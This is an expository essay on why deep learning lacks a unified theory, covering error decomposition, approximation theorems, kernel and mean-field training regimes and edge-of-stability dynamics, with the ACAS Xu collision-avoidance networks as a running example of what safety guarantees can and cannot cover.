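# Why deep learning has no unified theory, and what that means for guarantees on safety-critical networks

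## What must a theory of deep learning explain, and what counts as a guarantee?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the formula's outputs match the examples. Engineers found most of the methods by trial and error, and explanations of why they work have come more slowly. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is on its way, but they begin by admitting that the field has "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how" trained networks perform so well.

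The field has many partial results. Simon and colleagues trace them to the mid-twentieth century, when researchers asked which functions simple models could represent. Statisticians later asked when learning from a finite sample carries over to new cases. Their answers, together with optimisation theory, gave complete guarantees for simple learning systems. But multilayer networks trained and generalised better than those guarantees could explain.

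### Networks, losses and training

A network is a function f(x; θ). The input x is a list of numbers, and θ contains all the adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, and passes the results to the next layer.

One example is a small network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA have been developing. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the network's seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The network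 outputs a score for each possible turn advisory, and the lowest score marks the best one.

Developers first kept these scores in a lookup table, which takes up over 2GB according to *Reluplex* (2017). That was too large for existing avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) trained networks to reproduce the table. One version splits the input space into 45 pieces by previous advisory and time to loss of separation, leaving five inputs in each.

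Training needs a measure of error. The loss ℓ(f(x; θ), y) is a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer y. Averaging it over the n training examples gives the empirical risk:

R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

What matters in use is the population risk, the expected loss on a new example from the distribution P that produced the training data:

R(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ℓ(f(x; θ), y)]

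The difference R(θ) − R̂(θ) is the generalisation gap. P is usually unknown, so developers cannot compute R(θ) and instead estimate it on test data kept out of training. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes test data from validation data, which developers use to tune a model before the final test.

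Gradient descent lowers the empirical risk by repeating one step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇R̂(θₜ)

The gradient ∇R̂ points in the direction where the empirical risk rises fastest, and the learning rate η scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one random example or a small batch, which takes much less computation. Anyone running the program can record every quantity in these formulas. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, because the equations are visible but their joint behaviour is nonlinear and involves very many variables.

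### Three sources of error

Suppose training returns a function f̃ from a family F, such as all networks of a given shape, and let R* be the lowest population risk that any predictor could reach. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet split the excess of f̃'s population risk over R* using two functions in F: f_F, which has the lowest population risk, and fₙ, which has the lowest empirical risk.

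R(f̃) − R* = [R(f_F) − R*] + [R(fₙ) − R(f_F)] + [R(f̃) − R(fₙ)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the search to F. The second is the estimation error, which comes from minimising an average over n examples instead of the true expectation. The third is the optimisation error, which arises because training may stop short of the minimum. It can be negative, because a run that stops early sometimes does better on new data than the exact minimiser would. The equation holds for any learning method because the intermediate terms cancel, so a theory has to supply bounds on the brackets.

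Each bracket corresponds to one of the field's classical questions. Expressivity is about whether the family contains a good function, generalisation is about whether a low loss on the training data carries over to new data, and optimisation is about whether gradient descent reaches a low empirical risk. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) both name these three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) keeps them, adds a heading for newer subjects such as robustness, transformers and scaling laws, and expands optimisation to include which solutions the algorithm tends to reach. Which solution it reaches matters for an overparameterised network, one with enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, because many settings of θ then share the same minimal empirical risk and the minimiser fₙ is no longer unique.

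To get a usable bound, theorists replace the equation by an inequality. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give its current form:

E[R(f̃)] − R* ≤ approximation error + 2 E[max over f in F of |R(f) − R̂(f)|] + E[R̂(f̃) − min over f in F of R̂(f)]

(Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum.) The middle term involves the whole family because training picked f̃ after seeing the data. The training average is an unbiased estimate for a function fixed in advance, but not for one selected because its training average was low.

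The cost of this precaution is easy to compute in the simplest case. Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, derives a bound for a finite family and a loss between 0 and 1: with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in F satisfies

|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the right-hand side is 1.6 percentage points for a single function and only 3.1 for a million candidate functions. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million functions, which makes the right-hand side about 3,300 percentage points. That bound is vacuous, since no error rate exceeds 100%. The network may still generalise well, but we can't show that by counting functions.

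### A case where all three errors are bounded

The whole argument holds for some learning methods. The standard example is a linear classifier f(x; θ) = θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input and only the weights θ change. Its loss, such as the logistic loss common in classification, is convex in θ, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped and every local minimum is a global one.

Bach's proof for SGD is short enough to follow. Let θ* be the best weight vector, at distance at most D from the starting point. Let the feature vectors have length at most r and let the loss have slope at most G, so that no gradient is longer than Gr. Use each training example once only. Every step then follows, on average, the gradient of the population risk itself, and convexity gives

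E‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ E‖θₜ₋₁ − θ*‖² − 2η E[R(θₜ₋₁) − R(θ*)] + η²G²r²

In words, each step brings the weights closer to θ* in proportion to how much excess risk remains, apart from a small penalty for noise. Adding up the n inequalities cancels all the distances except the first and the last. With η = D/(Gr√n), the average θ̄ of the weight vectors along the way satisfies

E[R(θ̄)] − R(θ*) ≤ GrD/√n

This inequality covers estimation and optimisation together for the algorithm that actually ran, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in it. With G = 1, r = 1, D = 10 and a million examples, the expected excess loss is at most 0.01.

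One can also bound the estimation and optimisation errors separately. Bach bounds the estimation error by 4GrD/√n and the optimisation error, after t steps of ordinary gradient descent, by a constant times GrD/√t. Together these give a bound of the same form as the one for a single pass of SGD, but reaching it takes about n² gradient computations instead of n. Bottou and Bousquet similarly found that, for large datasets, stochastic methods were the worst optimisers they compared but generalised best for a given computing time. So even in the convex case, it's a mistake to treat optimisation and generalisation as separate problems.

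The approximation error remains, since a linear function of a few fixed features may fit the target badly. Kernel methods reduce it by using an infinitely long list of features, which the computer handles through a similarity function k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) without writing the list out. Training stays convex, and the bound still applies because it does not depend on the number of parameters. For common kernels, the approximation error can be made as small as desired for almost any target. According to Bach, if the family of functions is flexible enough, driving the excess convex loss to zero also drives the excess classification error rate to zero.

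A complete guarantee can still be weak. If the target function lies in the kernel's function space, the excess risk shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. If we assume only that the target has well-behaved first derivatives, the rate in Bach's example slows to n^(−1/(d+1)) for d inputs. Halving that bound takes 64 times as much data with the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, and 2¹⁰⁰¹ times as much with a thousand inputs.

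For a deep network, the proof fails at the step that turned a gradient into progress towards θ*. The parameters of different layers multiply one another, so the loss is not convex in θ and that step is no longer valid. Jiao and colleagues show that classical analyses work around this by assuming the optimisation error is zero, as do newer ones that limit the size of the weights instead of their number. Some analyses do bound all three errors, but for a special design of many small subnetworks side by side, trained by a version of gradient descent that pulls the parameters back inside fixed limits after each step. Jiao and colleagues list the dependence on particular architectures and training constraints among the open problems. There is therefore still no end-to-end guarantee, covering representation, training and generalisation together, for the networks and training methods in ordinary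 use.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Even the convex theorem concerns an average over inputs, and a safety engineer may need a different kind of guarantee. Guarantees differ in what they quantify over. In the table, θ̂ is the parameters of one finished network and A is the training procedure. The claims about the collision-avoidance network are illustrations, not established results.

| The guarantee covers | Formal statement | Example claim |
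|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs from a fixed distribution P | Pr over x ∼ P of [f(x; θ̂) is wrong] ≤ ε | In encounters drawn from a given traffic model, the network's advisory differs from the table's at most once in 1,000 |
| Every input in a stated set X, for one network | For all x in X: f(x; θ̂) meets the specification | Whenever the intruder is close, dead ahead and approaching, this network never gives "hold course" the lowest score |
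| Every network the training procedure might produce | For all training sets S and random seeds s in a stated collection: A(S, s) has property Q | Retraining on the table with any seed yields a network that never prefers "hold course" in a close head-on encounter |
| The whole system in its environment | For all starting states z₀ in Z, disturbances w in W and times t: the state zₜ is not unsafe | From every starting position in a stated range, an aircraft that follows the advisories never comes within a set distance of the intruder |

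*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the networks performed as well as the original table in simulation, which is evidence about typical inputs. Failures could still be concentrated in one kind of case. If close head-on encounters make up one in 2,000 cases in the traffic model, a network could get every one of them wrong and still meet the one-in-1,000 claim. The claim also depends on P staying the same. Bach states that no guarantee is possible when the inputs met in use come from another distribution and nobody can assume anything about how close it is to P.

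An average-case prediction is weaker still. Simon and colleagues favour research that puts accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of rigorous worst-case bounds. A formula that predicts the test loss of most networks to within a percent would be good science, but it would be a guarantee only if someone also bounded how often, and by how much, it is wrong.

A guarantee for every input in a set X requires a choice of X and a specification, a precise statement of what the network must or must not do, but no distribution over inputs. In aviation, the choice of X starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the documented range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Reluplex* presents a tool for proving properties of this kind, with the ACAS Xu networks as its case study. The proof is about the finished network and doesn't use information about how it was trained. This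 suits the static networks that Agogino and colleagues consider, whose parameters don't change after training. A proof about a static network remains valid while that network is in use, but developers need a new proof if they replace it with a retrained one.

Covering every network that a procedure might produce would remove that burden, and this is where learning theory has to do the work. A generalisation bound goes part of the way. It has the form

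Pr over S of [R(A(S)) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

so it does concern the procedure, but it allows for unlucky training sets, a fraction δ of them, and for each remaining network it limits only the average loss. Ruling out a bad advisory on every input and for every seed is a much stronger demand.

An aircraft collision develops over many seconds, as each advisory changes the geometry that produces the network's next input, and nothing discussed so far covers that process. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on these networks examines single input-output steps and leaves out this feedback loop. They analysed an approximation of the loop with perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. A proof of safety under such favourable assumptions would be hard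 to carry over to real flight, but a failure under them is stronger evidence against the network, because sensor error, pilot behaviour or an erratic intruder can't explain it.

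## What can a network represent, and why is that not enough?

A network can replace the ACAS Xu lookup table only if some setting of its weights reproduces the table closely enough. Whether such a setting exists is a question of expressivity, which concerns only the approximation error. Given enough units, one nearly always exists, but the theorems that establish this leave out most of what a safety claim needs.

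### The universal approximation theorem

The classical theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of N units between the input and the output:

G(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), j = 1, …, N

The fixed nonlinear function σ is the activation. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, allowed any continuous σ that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous function f on the cube [0,1]ᵈ and every ε > 0, some finite N and some weights give

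|G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs and any non-decreasing activation that rises from 0 to 1, even one with jumps. Hornik (1991) showed that any continuous, bounded, non-constant activation also works, even if it doesn't have this rising shape. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, credit Leshno and colleagues with the result that a continuous activation works exactly when it isn't a polynomial. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), meets this condition.

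This is a worst-case statement because it holds for every x. Suppose we interpolate the ACAS Xu table to get continuous scores. A network within ε of every score then gives the same advisory as the table wherever the best score is at least 2ε better than the second best. Where the gap is smaller, the advisories may differ.

Approximating the decision directly is harder, because a decision jumps from one label to another and a continuous network can't reproduce the jump. Cybenko proved that a network can still make the total volume of misclassified inputs as small as we like, but he pointed out that this does not control where those inputs lie. For a single closed region, he showed that a network can confine the errors to a narrow band just outside the region's edge.

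The theorem does not cover the number of units needed, how to find the weights, or how the network behaves outside the compact set. Hornik and colleagues stated that they did not address how many units a given accuracy requires. In one dimension, a staircase gives an estimate. If the slope of f is never steeper than K, a network can approximate f to within an error of ε using K/ε evenly spaced step-shaped units, each adding the change in f since the previous step. For a maximum slope of 10 and an error of 0.01, this takes 1,000 units.

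The same idea extends to d dimensions by cutting the cube into cells of side δ. Mukherjee and Talukdar give a version with two hidden layers that uses roughly (1/δ)ᵈ units and controls only the average error. With δ = 0.01, that is about 100 units for one input and 10 billion for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

Some functions are much cheaper. Barron showed in 1993 that the right quantity to look at is

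‖f‖_B = ∫ ‖w‖ |f̃(w)| dw

where f̃(w) is the strength of frequency w in f, so that rapid oscillation makes ‖f‖_B large. On a ball of radius r, one hidden layer of m + 1 units can bring the mean squared error down to 4r²‖f‖_B²/m. The number of inputs no longer appears as an exponent, although ‖f‖_B may itself be enormous for a function of many inputs. The bound also covers only an average over inputs.

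Cybenko assumes that networks can't approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so his proof doesn't produce any weights. The staircase construction does, but it uses the value of f at every grid point, whereas training uses only a finite sample and has to search for the weights.

An approximation theorem on a compact set does not constrain the network outside that set. For example, adding one unit, 1000·ReLU(x − 1), to any network leaves its output unchanged on [0,1] but changes it by 1,000 at x = 2. Any theorem about the network's behaviour on [0,1] applies equally to both versions. If the operational design domain sets the limits of the cube, a faulty sensor reading beyond those limits can therefore produce any advisory.

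Hornik and colleagues concluded that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs don't determine. The ACAS Xu table assigns definite scores to each input, so a network that reproduces it badly has either too few units or poor training.

### What depth adds

One hidden layer is enough in principle, yet practical networks have many. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, gave an elementary example of what the extra layers can do. It starts from the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0,1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. On that interval two ReLU units compute it exactly:

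m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The output can be fed into a second copy of the same two units. As x moves from 0 to ½, m(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. As x moves from ½ to 1, m(x) falls back to 0 and the second copy produces another tent. The result has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles both numbers, so 20 copies give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces from 40 units.

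In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point, so N units give at most N + 1 pieces. Matching the deep network therefore takes at least 1,048,575 units. The gap arises because adding a function with p pieces to one with q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while feeding one into the other can give pq.

Perhaps exact matching is too much to ask. Telgarsky's argument covers approximation as well. Take n = 2²⁰ evenly spaced points at which the deep network's output alternates between 0 and 1, and count a competitor as correct if it is on the right side of ½. A competitor with t straight pieces crosses ½ at most 2t − 1 times, which leaves at most 2t intervals on which its answer is constant. The correct answers alternate inside each interval, so it gets at least a third of the points wrong in any interval that holds three or more. Counting the points gives

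error rate ≥ (n − 4t) / 3n

A single hidden layer of 100,000 units still gets more than 20% of the points wrong, against none for the 40-unit network.

The effect also holds for networks with more than one hidden layer. In *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, Telgarsky (2016) proved that for every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to an average error below 1/64. For k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units can't approximate it that closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a sharper version, in which the deep network's depth grows with the square of the shallow network's depth instead of the cube.

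*From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the theorem does not show that practical tasks have such a structure, or that training would find the compact network if they did. The function is also too sensitive for a safety-critical system. Its slope reaches 2²⁰, so changing the input by less than a millionth can swing the output from 0 to 1.

The case for depth is weaker for smooth targets. A 2021 theorem by Kohler and Langer, as described by Mukherjee and Talukdar, shows that a wide network of moderate depth and a deep network of fixed width can reach the same accuracy. In both designs the number of units grows roughly like Mᵈ, where M sets the accuracy and d is the number of inputs, so for these targets depth does not stop the network's size from growing exponentially with d.

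### Limits for transformers

Theorists have also proved upper limits on what transformers, the networks behind large language models, can compute. A transformer reads a sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that if a transformer's internal numbers have a length in bits proportional to log n, everything it computes in one pass lies in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n, where each gate can count how many of its inputs are on.

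Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the high degree of parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale. They expect similar restrictions on any architecture that is equally parallel. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numerical precision far beyond what is practical, so more accurate arithmetic is unlikely to remove the limit.

One task is to name the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. Complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length. But a model that writes down the order after each swap and reads it back has to handle only one swap at a time. Each written step adds another pass through the layers, so the computation can grow with the list. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that such intermediate steps let a transformer compute more, and how much more depends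 on how many steps it may take.

These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, so they don't restrict what an ACAS Xu network can represent, because it takes a small, fixed number of inputs.

### Networks that exist but are hard to find

A safety engineer needs a network that is accurate and whose properties can be proved, but an accurate network is not necessarily easy to prove things about. For example, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero for every x. Interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, bounds a network's outputs by tracking a lower and an upper limit through each operation. It treats the two terms as unrelated, so for x between 0 and 1 it gives only the bounds −1 and 1. Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though one is far easier to certify.

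*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that networks can be certifiable without losing expressive power. For every continuous function on a compact set and every tolerance δ, some ReLU network stays within δ of the function, and interval arithmetic gives nearly exact ranges for the network's outputs on every box of inputs. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended this to other well-behaved activations, but also proved that no efficient general method can construct such networks. Using a more precise analysis than interval arithmetic does not remove this limit. Such networks may still be easy to construct for particular functions.

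Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) found that for some problems, no algorithm can compute an accurate and stable network from the data, even though such networks exist. A network is stable if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output.

A toy problem shows how a solution can exist and still be uncomputable. The task is to choose w between 0 and 1 so that a·w is as small as possible. The best choice is 0 if a is positive and 1 if a is negative. A program can read only finitely many decimal places of a before it outputs w. If all of them are zero, a later digit could still make either 0 or 1 the right answer. So no program can approximate the best w for every a. The failure is harmless here, because when a is that close to zero, every w gives nearly the same value of a·w.

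*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a comparable result, that for a particular shallow network no algorithm can always approximate the weights that minimise the loss. As in the toy problem, this applies to the weights, not to the function the network computes, so an algorithm may still be able to find a good function.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a result about the outputs themselves, which matters more for safety. For many simple classification problems, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture yields a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist for the same problems. The theorem leaves open whether a method that adapts the architecture to the problem could do better.

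*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on recovering images from scanner measurements, describes the conditions under which Antun, Colbrook and Hansen could compute accurate and stable networks, such as their FIRENET. One condition is "sparsity in levels", which roughly means that a few significant coefficients describe the image at each scale of detail. Whether an algorithm can find a safe network therefore depends on the structure of the problem and can't be determined from a general existence theorem.

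### Can a universal approximator be safe?

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), a preprint, goes much further than any of these results, arguing that every useful universal approximator must fail catastrophically on a dense set of inputs, whatever its architecture or training. If this were right, it would be pointless to try to prove anything about an ACAS Xu network.

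Yao asserts, citing a theorem of Whitney, that almost all smooth functions have dense singularities. Large networks can approximate any smooth function, so Yao infers that almost all large networks also have dense singularities, and then that any useful one must.

We can't infer that networks have a property just because typical functions in the space they approximate have it. For example, polynomials can approximate every continuous function on [0,1] as closely as we like. Almost every continuous function, in the standard topological sense, has no derivative at any point, yet every polynomial has a derivative everywhere. The premise that typical smooth maps have dense singularities is also doubtful, because Whitney's theorem shows that typical smooth maps of the plane fold along curves and have cusps at isolated points, and these sets are not dense.

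Nor does a statement about most networks settle the case of one network. Set all the output weights of a trillion-parameter network to zero and it computes a constant, which is as stable as a function can be. Yao would reply that a constant is useless. But the universal approximation theorem also provides useful counterexamples. Suppose the target f changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, and the network G stays within η of f on the cube. Then for any two inputs in the cube at most δ apart,

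|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ |G(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − G(x′)| ≤ 2η + Kδ

With K = 1, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the output changes by at most 0.02. So if a task has a stable solution, some network is both accurate and stable on it.

Yao's second line of argument counts the boundaries at which ReLU units switch on or off and treats each one as a place where a catastrophe occurs. But a ReLU network's output is continuous across these boundaries; only its slope changes. A single tent map, for example, has such a boundary at ½, and moving the input by 0.01 there changes the output by at most 0.02. One of the preprint's worked examples also puts the greatest safe complexity at about 0.00003, where complexity is the number of neurons or parameters, so even a network with one neuron would count as unsafe.

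Adversarial examples are more serious evidence. These are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network err, and researchers have found them for many kinds of trained network. Yao takes them as proof that real tasks are themselves unstable. However, the network's answer is an error only because the correct answer has stayed the same, so the instability is in the trained network, not the task. Adversarial examples are good evidence that ordinary training often misses the stable solutions, but not that no such solutions exist.

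Yao also derives a corollary that no universal approximator can give mathematical guarantees about another, and concludes that automated safety verification is impossible. The corollary rests on the same faulty inference and assumes that a verifier must itself be a universal approximator of the unsafe kind. *Reluplex* had already proved properties of individual ACAS Xu networks in 2017 by searching through the on and off states of their ReLU units.

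## Why does training succeed, and how far can theory predict it?

Even if an accurate network for ACAS Xu exists, gradient descent has to find its weights. It usually succeeds, although the loss isn't convex. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) call gradient descent's ability to reach zero training loss from random initial weights one of the mysteries of the field.

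Even a network with two weights shows the difficulty. Let f(x) = abx, with a single training example x = 1, y = 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit the example exactly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is ½. A convex function can't rise between two minima, so this loss isn't convex. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient descent started exactly there never moves, although the loss falls in some directions. This is a saddle point, and training that starts close to one is very slow at first. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, note that the losses of real networks have many saddle points.

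### The kernel regime

Jacot and colleagues found that the difficulty goes away in very wide networks, because the weights then hardly have to move. Close to the initial weights θ₀, a network is nearly linear in θ:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a linear model with fixed features ∇f(x; θ₀), so training it is a convex problem.

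Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ be the residual on example i, and take ½ Σᵢ rᵢ² as the loss. (Leaving out the division by n changes only the speed of training.) With very small steps, gradient descent follows

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

The residual on example j changes at the rate ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

dr/dt = −K r, where Kⱼᵢ = ∇f(xⱼ; θ₀)·∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)

The similarity function that fills the matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then

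d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀK r ≤ −2λ_min ‖r‖², and so ‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λ_min t) ‖r(0)‖

When K is positive definite, meaning that λ_min is above zero, the training error decays exponentially to zero. This condition is easy to satisfy at infinite width. According to *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026), the inputs only need to be distinct, and the activation must be continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. In a network without biases, no input may be a multiple of another.

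But λ_min can be positive and still tiny. Suppose two inputs have gradients of length 1 whose inner product is 0.999. The eigenvalues of K are then 1.999 and 0.001, so the network learns the average of the two labels about 2,000 times faster than the difference between them. If a network in this regime were trained on the ACAS Xu table, a sharp change in score between neighbouring entries would be among the last things it learned. Jacot and colleagues suggest this ordering is a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow components, which may be mostly noise.

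The same equations determine the trained network's output on a new input x. If k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and each training input, then

f(x; θ_final) = f(x; θ₀) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ r(0)

So in this regime we can predict the whole trained function without running the training.

All of this depends on the weights staying close to where they started. Take one hidden layer of N ReLU units, f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), with each aⱼ fixed at 1 or −1 and inputs of length 1. A survey that is also called *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) bounds how fast each wⱼ can move. Adding up that motion over the whole of training gives

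distance moved by wⱼ ≤ (2/λ) √(n/N) ‖r(0)‖

where n is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix at the start. In a network 100 times wider, each unit moves at most a tenth as far. The output can still change by as much as before, since it adds up N changes of size about 1/√N and multiplies the sum by 1/√N. The features, that is, what the individual hidden units compute, therefore stay practically the same while the output comes to fit the data. This is the kernel regime, also called lazy training.

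The proofs require networks far wider than those used in practice. One bound in the survey grows like n⁴, where n is the number of training examples. For a million images, that means about 10²⁴ units, ignoring constants, while networks built for datasets of that size are barely more than 10⁴ units wide. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) reduces the required width for deep ReLU networks to one that grows linearly with n, but even a million units would be about a hundred times the width of those networks.

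*Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proved that, for classification with one hidden layer, gradient descent can fit n training examples with a width that grows like a power of log n. The theorem also covers new data, giving a test error of ε from roughly 1/ε² examples. The required width and number of examples both depend on how widely the limiting kernel separates the classes. So a guarantee doesn't always require a very wide network, but this one relies on the kernel separating the classes well.

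Fixed features are a more serious limitation, because ordinary networks can do better than any fixed kernel. *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) proves this for targets that are themselves small networks with d inputs and perpendicular weight vectors. Gradient descent reaches a population risk that shrinks faster than 1/d as d grows, while any kernel method that uses a number of examples polynomial in d has a risk of at least a constant times 1/d. Simon and colleagues add that kernel theory often overestimates how much data real networks need, but they also cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) stays close to the linear regime.

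### When the features change

Whether the two-weight network is lazy depends on its starting weights. Its kernel on the single training example is a² + b². From a = 10, b = 0, changing b by about 0.1 is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, so the kernel stays at about 100 and the linear approximation is excellent. From a = b = 0.03, both weights have to grow to 1, which raises the kernel from 0.0018 to 2 and makes the linear approximation useless.

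We can still solve the second case exactly. If the target is c instead of 1 and a = b at the start, the product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(c − s)

The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat stretch near the saddle point and then a fast rise. For c = 1, s gets halfway to its target at t ≈ 3.5, but for c = 0.1 it doesn't get there until t ≈ 23.5. Simon and colleagues describe work by Saxe and others on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. For suitable data and initial weights, the training equations split into separate equations whose solutions are curves of this kind. The network learns the strongest component of the relation between inputs and outputs first, then the next strongest, and so on.

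An experiment by Chizat and others, reproduced by Simon and colleagues, shows the same contrast in a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, trained to imitate a three-unit network on two-dimensional inputs. Only a multiplier α on the output differed between runs. With α = 0.1, the weights grew a lot and gathered around the directions of the three target units. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell. A large multiplier turns small movements of the weights into large changes in output, so the loss can fall with little change in the features.

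Theorists use the same idea to get an infinite-width limit with feature learning. They divide the output by N instead of √N, so that each unit has to move a noticeable distance to make up for it. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) treats the units of a one-hidden-layer network like the particles of a fluid and follows only their density ρ in the space of weights. Write σ(x; θ) for the output of a unit with weights θ. Up to constants, the density obeys

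∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ(x; θ)]

Each unit moves downhill on Ψ, towards weights for which its output better matches the remaining error. The equation no longer distinguishes networks that differ only in the order of their units. SGD on a finite network stays close to the equation's solution, with explicit bounds on the difference. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) puts a multiplier α into this equation and recovers the kernel regime when α is large.

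The mean-field equation describes feature learning, but it is nonlinear and has no general solution like the exponential decay above, so theorists have to analyse it problem by problem. The convergence proof applies in the kernel regime, where networks don't learn features. A network can't be in both limits at once, which is part of why the two theories don't combine.

### The edge of stability

The equations so far treat training as continuous motion, whereas real gradient descent takes finite steps and can overshoot. On the quadratic ½λx², whose curvature is λ, each step gives

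xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) xₜ

If the curvature λ is below 2/η, x shrinks towards the minimum. Above that threshold, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. A curvature of 150 multiplies x by −0.5 at each step, but a curvature of 210 multiplies it by −1.1, which makes it almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of a network's training loss. Many convergence proofs assume that it stays below 2/η throughout training, where η is the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* and found that it usually doesn't stay below 2/η.

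They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, using all 5,000 at every step. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature, more widely each time, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then resumed its long-run fall, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. On a quadratic, training would have diverged. In another run, they cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately started climbing again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

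The same thing happened in eleven architectures, each with two different losses, and in a transformer trained on text. Training can avoid the edge of stability, but it is then very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network with practically infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping this network stable would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

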